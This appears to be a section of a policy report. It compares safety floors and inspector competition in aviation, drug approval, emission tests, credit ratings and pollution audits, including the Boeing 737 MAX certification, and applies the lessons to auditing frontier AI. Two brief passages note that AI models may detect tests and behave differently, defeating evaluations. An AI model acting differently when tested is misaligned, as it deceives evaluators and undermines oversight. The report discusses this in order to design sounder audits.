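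Some commuter airlines came under the stricter rules because they flew aircraft with more than 30 seats. In 1991–95 these airlines had 2.4 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, less than half the rate of the established jet airlines. The stricter rules may have helped, but these were also larger companies with newer aircraft, and some had chosen to follow the rules before they had to.

A company can also be safer than the law requires. In the 1970s, commuter airlines that flew as partners of Allegheny, a larger airline, matched the safety record of jets under the same weak rules as other commuter airlines. Allegheny had a reason to supervise its partners because its name was on the service.

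The FAA announced in December 1995 that scheduled airlines flying planes with ten or more seats would have to meet the stricter rules, and the change took effect in 1997. Savage expected it to cover more than 98% of commuter flying.

The commuter record is good evidence that a stricter safety floor can lower risk. It is weaker evidence on whether a floor loosens the link between risk and the number of competitors, because nobody compared commuter routes with many airlines to those with few.

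Savage tried to estimate how many deaths deregulation caused. New jet airlines accounted for about 1.3 extra deaths a year, airlines in financial trouble for 2.5, and the replacement of jets by commuter aircraft for between 5 and 8. The total was 9 to 12 deaths a year, at a time when about 110 passengers a year died in American air accidents. Safety rules therefore probably didn't fully offset the effects of competition, though Savage calls some of these estimates "very crude". Cheaper flights also led some people to fly instead of drive, which saved an estimated 200 to 300 lives a year on the roads.

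### Why a drug company can't win by skipping trials

An airline needs a certificate to start flying, but after that, enforcement depends on inspectors finding violations. A drug company faces stricter rules because it can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1962, the company has had to show not only that the drug is safe but also that it works.

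After laboratory and animal studies, the company normally tests the drug in three phases. In the first, it gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to learn how the body handles it and which doses are tolerable. In the second, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to find a useful dose and see whether the drug seems to help. In the third, it tests the drug in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA staff review the results, often with access to individual patients' data, and inspect the factory.

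A drug company that skips the final trials to beat a rival cannot sell its drug. Companies still race by recruiting patients faster or preparing the next trial before the current one ends, but the legal standard of evidence is the same however many rivals they have. This resembles Qi's model of release timing, in which an enforced quality standard removes the incentive to launch early.

The standard is less strict for some drugs. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some treatments for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises to confirm the benefit later. Once sales begin, the company has less reason to hurry with the confirming trial. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that such a trial be under way before approval.

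### Pressure on the reviewers

A company that can't sell without approval loses sales every month the review lasts. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target times for its decisions. At first these were 12 months for most new drugs and six for the most urgent.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that once the FDA had review deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds that the company would later withdraw them for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning.

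The estimates are very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. For withdrawals, the range of plausible values ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff argued that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that correcting the errors removed the evidence for a safety problem. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found both the bunching and more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

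Difficult drugs might explain part of the pattern, since they may keep reviewers busy until the last weeks before a deadline and also cause more problems later, even if nobody rushed. The deadlines also do not measure competition, because they apply equally to drugs with no rivals. But they show how regulators can come under pressure to work faster when the law stops companies from cutting their own tests.

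If the FDA misses its target date, the drug company still has to wait for a decision, which limits the damage. Under two of the American AI proposals described earlier, the developer could go ahead without one.

Some makers of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, put cruder pressure on reviewers. A 1984 law let them win approval by showing that a copy reaches the bloodstream like the original, without repeating the full trials. Many companies entered, and the first copies approved could earn far more than later ones. By 1989 investigators had found that some companies had given FDA employees money or gifts, and that some had submitted false data. Vitarin, for example, had tested the brand-name capsules in place of its own. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to bar offenders from seeking further approvals.

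After generic drugs are approved, price competition might reward the manufacturer that spends least on quality control, because hospitals and pharmacies can easily compare prices but can't see how carefully a factory works. The number of recalls is an unreliable measure of quality. American drug companies start most recalls themselves, so more recalls could mean more faulty batches or managers who are quicker to admit a fault. Competition could affect both, since a company with many rivals may spend less on production and may also fear losing customers permanently if it recalls a product.

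### How far the comparison with AI goes

Safety is easier to measure for airlines and drugs than for frontier AI. An inspector can check whether an airline replaced a part on time, and researchers can run a trial to compare how many patients fall ill with and without a drug. Nobody can run such a trial to find out whether an AI model causes a catastrophe. Developers have to test for warning signs instead, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

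Airlines also produce far more accident data than AI developers do. The carriers in Savage's comparison made almost seven million departures a year in the early 1990s. Even so, Rose relied mainly on total accidents because fatal ones were too rare to study precisely, since the average airline in that sample had one about every six years. AI has had serious incidents but not the kind of catastrophe that floors aim to prevent, and there are few releases to learn from. If each of the 44 major models that Amar Ujala counted in 2026 had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 41% chance that none of them did. One year without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that a floor worked, and even weaker evidence that it reduced the effect of competition.

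Aviation regulators have had time to learn from crashes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety* treats lessons from past accidents as central to safety work, but warns that future threats will probably differ from past ones. The FAA struggled to keep its standards current even for a fleet that hardly changed in 16 years, and an approved drug stays the same molecule for as long as it is sold. The problem is much bigger for AI because a developer may replace its best model within months, so a test designed for one generation may miss the dangers of the next. A regulator could respond by setting the required level of safety in law and updating the tests more often, but it would need staff who can keep up with the developers.

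The greatest difference between these industries and AI is who gets hurt. Most victims of an air crash are passengers and crew, and most victims of a bad drug are patients who took it. Their families can sue, customers can leave and pilots can refuse to fly. These reactions reinforce the legal floor, even though the loss of passengers after a crash is small and brief. With AI, the victims may never have used the product, as in the earlier hospital example, and the developer's customers may be happy with it. AI developers would then face less market pressure than airlines do, and safety would depend more on the legal floor.

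## What happens when inspectors compete for customers?

Governments often have private inspectors check compliance with safety rules and let each regulated company or person choose an inspector. A strict inspector may then lose business to a lenient one. Even if the law sets the same floor for everybody, competition among inspectors can determine how strictly they enforce it.

### Car emission tests in New York

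New York State requires emission tests for cars and lets licensed repair shops, petrol stations and dealers carry them out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Every car of the same age faced the same legal standard, so differences between stations reflected how they applied it.

The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. Stations make most of their money from later repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

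A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's onboard computer. The computer won't finish rechecking all its systems until the car has been driven a good deal, but the test allows two unfinished checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and one on newer cars. The trick therefore works better on older cars.

For each station, the researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. The average was 1.6. They then compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, year and area. Each extra station nearby raised the chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, this increase is equivalent to about one in every 80 failing cars.

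| Cars or stations | Change in pass rate for each extra station nearby |
|---|---|
| All cars | +0.09 points |
| Model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 points |
| Model year 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 points |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 points |

New stations responded about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few loyal customers, and 40% of them closed within a year.

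Stations might also pass more cars in areas with many stations for reasons unrelated to competition, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours. To check this, the researchers looked at 442 stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby. Bennett and his co-authors still don't claim to have proved that competition causes higher pass rates, because stations don't choose their locations at random.

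For newer cars, where the rule left less room for cheating, the number of competitors no longer made a measurable difference. Part of the reason may be that newer cars fail less often, which gives a lenient station fewer chances to help. Even so, this result is some of the best evidence that a better-designed rule can weaken the link between competition and conduct.

Nearby rivals had a small measured effect. If no station had a neighbour within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have been failed over the four years, an increase of about 2%. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older type of test, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail pass by fraud. Drivers will travel more than two blocks for a lenient test, so a station without close neighbours still has competitors. The study measures only the effect of adding one more nearby rival,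 and the total effect of letting drivers choose could be much larger.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, and visited every station at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition affected pass rates despite a level of supervision that AI auditors may never face.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Companies that issue bonds pay credit rating agencies to grade the bonds' risk of default. Regulators use the grades to limit which bonds banks, insurers and pension funds may hold, so a generous rating can let these institutions hold bonds that a stricter rating would rule out.

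Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Where its share rose by 14 percentage points, the two older agencies rated about one company in five a step higher. With stricter statistical controls, the estimate was one in nine.

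Their ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the value of a good reputation. Defaults come years after a rating, so investors are slow to find out which agencies are accurate. An agency that expects large future profits has a reason to protect its reputation, but a new rival reduces those profits. The same reasoning explains why a safety pact becomes harder to keep as more companies join it.

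Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. This counts against the alternative explanation that defaults in those industries were hard to predict to begin with. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries.

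Research on government bonds is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and reports that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings. The evidence that competition corrupts inspectors is therefore stronger for emission tests, where researchers could compare millions of similar cars, than for credit ratings.

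### A trial with polluting factories

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. To keep audits honest, the rules barred a factory from using the same audit firm for more than three years in a row and let the state's pollution board decertify auditors for false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

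Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the pollution board in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half receiving 52,500.

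Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under each set. The firms were evidently able to audit honestly when they had a reason to.

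About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new rules, a modest fall compared with the differences between factories. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for them. Better audits would probably have achieved less if officials had been unwilling to act on them.

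The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. They argue that each part needs the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would weigh the risk of being caught by repeated readings against the business that a reputation for leniency brings. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

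The trial also didn't experimentally vary the number of auditors. There were 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and those working under the new rules didn't have to please factories to get work. A government can therefore have many private auditors without making them compete for clients.

### Private regulators for AI

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators to enforce them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Supporters hope competition would lead regulators to invent better and cheaper ways of testing new models, which officials might struggle to do alone. New York's stations show that regulators might compete on leniency instead.

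*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market by adding regulators to Han and colleagues' race. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to take precautions. In the paper's main example, good testing costs 1 unit more than poor testing and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor testing never catches one.

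The government can't directly see which regulators test well, so it has to pay them by results. Under a "bounty incentive", the government pays a regulator only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it finds unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. The table uses the model's formulas with a payment of 1.2 units.

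| How AI companies behave | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, poor testing | Vigilant, good testing | Vigilant, poor testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator tests well | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

If companies are safe only when the regulator tests well, a bounty for catching unsafe companies fails to reward good testing. Good testing deters the companies, so the regulator has nobody to catch and loses what it invested, however large the bounty is. Under the vigilant incentive, the regulator keeps its payment because it has deterred unsafe behaviour, and it earns more than a careless rival as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of good testing.

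However, vigilant incentives don't always keep regulators careful. If companies are always safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. Regulators may then cut back on testing, which allows companies to become unsafe again. In the model, the market is in this state some of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the government finds every failure that a regulator misses. If it finds only a fraction q of them, a careless regulator often keeps its payment, so the payment has to exceed the extra cost of good testing divided by q. The payment must be more than twice the extra cost if the government finds half of the failures, and more than five times the extra cost if it finds one in five. Bova and his co-authors accept that the government would need its own way to monitor AI companies.

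A more serious gap is that the model matches companies with regulators, so companies can't shop for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market, companies would pay more to regulators who were likely to judge them favourably. The government's payment would then have to make up for the customers that strict regulators lose, as well as the cost of good testing.

They also compare the market with a government that inspects companies itself. If both are equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour, the government deters more of it. They still favour the market because private regulators stop investing where precautions would cost more than they are worth, while the government keeps punishing companies in those cases. But they find that this advantage matters little once accidents do enough harm to outsiders. For catastrophic risks, the model therefore supports government inspection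 more strongly than their conclusion suggests, if the government can hire good enough inspectors.

### Who chooses, pays, re-checks and removes?

The main choices in designing an AI audit are who selects the auditor, who pays them, who re-checks their work and who can remove them. The table compares the arrangements above.

| | Selects | Pays | Re-checks | Can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emission tests | Driver | Driver, at a fixed price | State | State |
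| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Almost nobody | State board |
| Gujarat, trial rules | Random draw | Central fund | Engineering colleges | State board |
| Regulatory market with vigilant incentives | AI company | AI company and government | Government | Government |

Who chooses the inspector may matter more than who pays. New York fixed the price of vehicle inspections, inspected the stations and could close them, but drivers could still choose another station. American drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, but they can't take a drug to a rival agency if they dislike the FDA's decision. Letting a manufacturer's own staff do official checks, as the FAA did at Boeing, gives the company even more control than letting it choose an outside inspector.

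An AI auditor could depend heavily on each client because it has so few potential clients. A repair shop loses little business when one driver leaves, but an auditor that offends one of the accord's six signatories loses a sixth of that market. More developers could therefore make auditors more independent, which is an unusual case of competition among developers helping safety.

An inspector's fee must cover the cost of an honest inspection and must not depend on the result. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, would meet both conditions without using taxpayers' money.

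AI audits are easier to re-check than factory audits in one respect. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a second team can run the same test on exactly the same model. Repeating the test would expose an auditor who invented results, but not a bad test. If the model can detect that it is being tested, both teams may get the same reassuring answer. Some of the second teams should therefore design their own tests.

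The government should have the power to remove auditors, and a developer should not be able to dismiss one over an unwelcome report. Gujarat's old rules show that this power achieves little if nobody gathers the evidence needed to use it.

The White House accord does poorly by these standards. Each signatory chooses its own external auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embed evaluators, who would see more than a visiting auditor would, but these arrangements are voluntary and the companies can end them.

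California's governor approved SB 813, a law on outside assessment of AI models, on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess the models. A state agency will direct the framework, and the organizations must have appropriate expertise. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

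Because the framework is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad assessment can avoid having one. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission with procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois legally requires audits, but a developer that must be audited can still look for a lenient auditor unless someone else chooses the auditor.

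The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, who have no customers to lose but have limited capacity. Gujarat's method is a compromise in which private auditors do most of the work and a public body assigns them. It would be harder to copy in a field with only two or three qualified auditors, because each developer would soon meet the same ones again and could offer them other work. A government could still pay auditors from a common fund, restrict their other business with developers and have its own staff repeat some tests.

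## How did competition weaken the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX?

Before a company can sell a new airliner, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety standards. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on 18 months of work and about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an international panel of regulators and the Transportation Department's Inspector General also found serious weaknesses in the certification.

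### A rival's order

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that was expected to use up to 15% less fuel. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead, for the end of the decade.

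American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years. In spring 2011, according to a New York Times account that the committee cites, American's chief executive warned Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 from Airbus. It also promised to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them an updated 737 that Boeing did not launch until August. One industry analyst estimated that the update would cost about $3 billion and a new design about $10 billion.

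Boeing and Airbus were both updating old designs, which isn't dangerous in itself. But the 737 dated from the 1960s and sat low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can make the wings stall and lose lift.

Boeing dealt with this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added it to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with earlier 737s. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

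### How a sales promise shaped the design

Airlines save money if pilots who already fly one model can switch to another with little training. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to move to the MAX after a computer course, without time in a flight simulator. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so a simulator requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

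Long before the FAA decided on pilot training in August 2016, Boeing had made avoiding simulator training a "design objective", the MAX's chief project engineer told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Any feature that might require more training therefore became a problem for the programme. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training.

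MCAS threatened the same goal. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

By then Boeing had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In a November 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required it to.

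FAA rules set stricter standards for systems whose failure would be more severe, and they don't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize and correct a wrong activation of MCAS, so it rated that failure as less than catastrophic. This rating made it possible to justify relying on one sensor. Although the law set the standard for each level of severity, Boeing's judgement did much to determine which level applied.

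In March 2016 Boeing expanded MCAS to operate at low speeds as well, where it could move the tail more. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of approving the redesign, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

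That June, after a test flight, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the system and gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of balance.

### The crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the motor that was moving the tail's stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain's maintenance entry didn't mention how they had regained control.

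The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. By then, China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

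MCAS was one of several causes. Indonesia's accident investigators also criticized maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the final Ethiopian report said too little about the pilots' performance. In its 2019 recommendations, the NTSB had found that Boeing's safety assessment did not consider how several simultaneous alarms might affect a crew. Certification was supposed to allow for pilots' mistakes, so those mistakes don't excuse its flaws.

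The FAA's (2022) review of the redesigned aircraft lists the original design's faults, beginning with MCAS's use of a single sensor, followed by its repeated commands and its power over the tail. The repair was small compared with the harm caused by leaving it out. In the version the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far.

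| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Discounts to Southwest if the FAA required simulator training | $200–391 million |
| Boeing's payment in a 2015 settlement of 13 FAA investigations into other problems | $12 million |
| Further penalties if Boeing broke that settlement | Up to $24 million |
| Cost of the two crashes to Boeing by January 2020 | Almost $19 billion |

The penalties in the settlement totaled less than a fifth of the smallest possible sum at stake with Southwest. If Boeing's managers expected similar fines for other violations, the fines would hardly have affected their choices. The cost of a crash should have affected them, but it could deter only managers who thought a crash was likely. The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found a failure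 "catastrophic".

### Was the rule too weak?

Inspectors could have enforced the rules fully and still approved a dangerous aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed designs. According to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), the Inspector General agreed that they had followed the established process, but found that limits in the FAA's guidance led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

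The MAX was legally an amendment to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737. The rule for such amendments required analysis of each change and the areas it affected, but not of how the changes worked together or how a crew would cope with them. MCAS looked much less dangerous on its own than in a cockpit where one faulty sensor could set off several alarms and move the tail.

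The rule also allowed exceptions where meeting the latest standards would be "impractical", and Boeing obtained one for cockpit alerts. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have generally had a central display that shows crews what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. The 737 had none. According to a Boeing presentation from June 2012, full compliance would create considerable cost and schedule risk and significantly affect pilot training. The presentation proposed telling the FAA that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain. The FAA agreed, although some experts think such a display might have reduced the confusion on both flights.

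A cost exception lets competition weaken the standard itself. Delay costs a manufacturer more when a rival is winning its customers, so compliance looks less practical just when the manufacturer is most tempted to avoid it. An exception that counted engineering costs but not lost sales would be less exposed to this pressure.

It is less clear that certifying the MAX as a new design would have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary asked a range of experts, who consistently said that a new certificate would not have meant more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet modern standards. He is right about the cockpit alerts. But Boeing might have kept the single sensor either way, since the company would still have been the one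 rating how dangerous a sensor failure was.

AI laws could have the same problem with updates. Developers can change a model many times, and if a law requires stricter tests for new models than for updated ones, they would have a reason to present a new model as an update.

### Was the rule adequate but poorly enforced?

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on the agency's behalf. It has done so for more than 50 years and expanded the practice in a new programme from 2005. The FAA delegates because manufacturers know their aircraft better than officials do and because it has limited staff. It was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and check new or safety-critical designs itself.

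The FAA first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. A high share was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Whether the FAA understood which tasks were dangerous mattered more than how many it delegated.

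The international panel that reviewed the certification judged that competition did not weaken it. The panel found that the FAA had too few specialists on the MAX and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). It also concluded that the agency's limited involvement left it unable to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying the system (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

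The Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew more than the agency did, but the committee documented four cases in which they failed to represent its interests. One agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS as a new function. At least four knew about the test pilot's ten-second response, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Another warned colleagues in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the problems behind both crashes. They discounted the warning, and it never reached the FAA. Not all of this conduct broke FAA rules.

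In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegated employees also depended on the company for their careers.

Officials also failed to act on violations they knew about. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in August 2017 that the warning didn't work on most of the fleet, but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. It delivered about 200 aircraft before the Lion Air crash without telling customers about the problem. The FAA's acting head confirmed that the warning had to work because it was part of the approved design. Yet as of September 2020, the committee knew of no penalty.

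### Did Boeing deceive the regulator?

The international panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, as Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports. Boeing's internal messages suggest that a motive was to avoid the cost of simulator training. In March 2017 the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of such training that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". That December he described to a colleague how he talked airlines out of it, and said that he saved the company "a sick amount" of money.

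In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. But in 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors tried over the MAX. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request.

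Deception is only part of the explanation. Boeing briefly mentioned MCAS in the list of changes it gave the FAA in 2012, so officials could have asked about it. The chief project engineer's ignorance suggests that some of the information wasn't shared even within Boeing. When the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, it already knew enough about MCAS to forecast more crashes.

The three explanations together account for the facts better than any one of them alone. Boeing's employees had a commercial reason to tell the FAA as little as possible, the rules often let them do so, and the agency had too few experts to notice what was missing. A duty to report the 2012 simulator result would probably have helped most, because the FAA would have seen evidence against the four-second assumption while Boeing could still change the design cheaply.

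### Two competitors were enough

Boeing and Airbus made almost all the world's large airliners. One competing product and the threat of losing one major customer were enough to change Boeing's plans within months. Competition can therefore put a safety floor under severe pressure even in an industry with very few firms. This fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which most of the risk comes from adding the second competitor.

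Boeing's history also gives little support to the idea that mergers make an industry safer. In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, another American maker of airliners. Current and former employees told the committee that schedules and costs gradually took priority over engineering after the merger. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, later said he meant to change the culture so that Boeing would run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". From 2013 to 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. A monopolist could have made the same choice, so pressure from shareholders, rather than from Airbus, may deserve some of the blame.

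Airbus was competing in the same market and also needed FAA approval to sell the A320neo to American airlines, but its aircraft had no comparable disaster. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing was trying to catch up, and its older airframe left it with harder engineering problems. The contrast fits race models in which the firm that is behind takes more risk, but two companies are too few to test them.

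### The 2020 reform and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the employees who carry out delegated work, and managers may not interfere with them. Before delegating decisions on critical design features, the agency must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. These provisions directly address the main failures in the MAX's certification.

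The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern cockpit alerts after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were not ready by then, and Congress exempted them that month in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. This was another requirement relaxed when compliance would have delayed an aircraft that customers were waiting for.

In February 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* warned that it was unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegated staff. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

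On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The plug filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline didn't need. Eight people had minor injuries and nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Because this wasn't recorded, nobody checked that the bolts had been put back.

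In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also cited the FAA, whose inspections had not dealt with Boeing's repeated failures to document such work. The 2020 law was unlikely to have prevented the door plug failure, because it mainly concerned the approval of designs, and even a strict test of a design can't detect manufacturing errors in individual aircraft.

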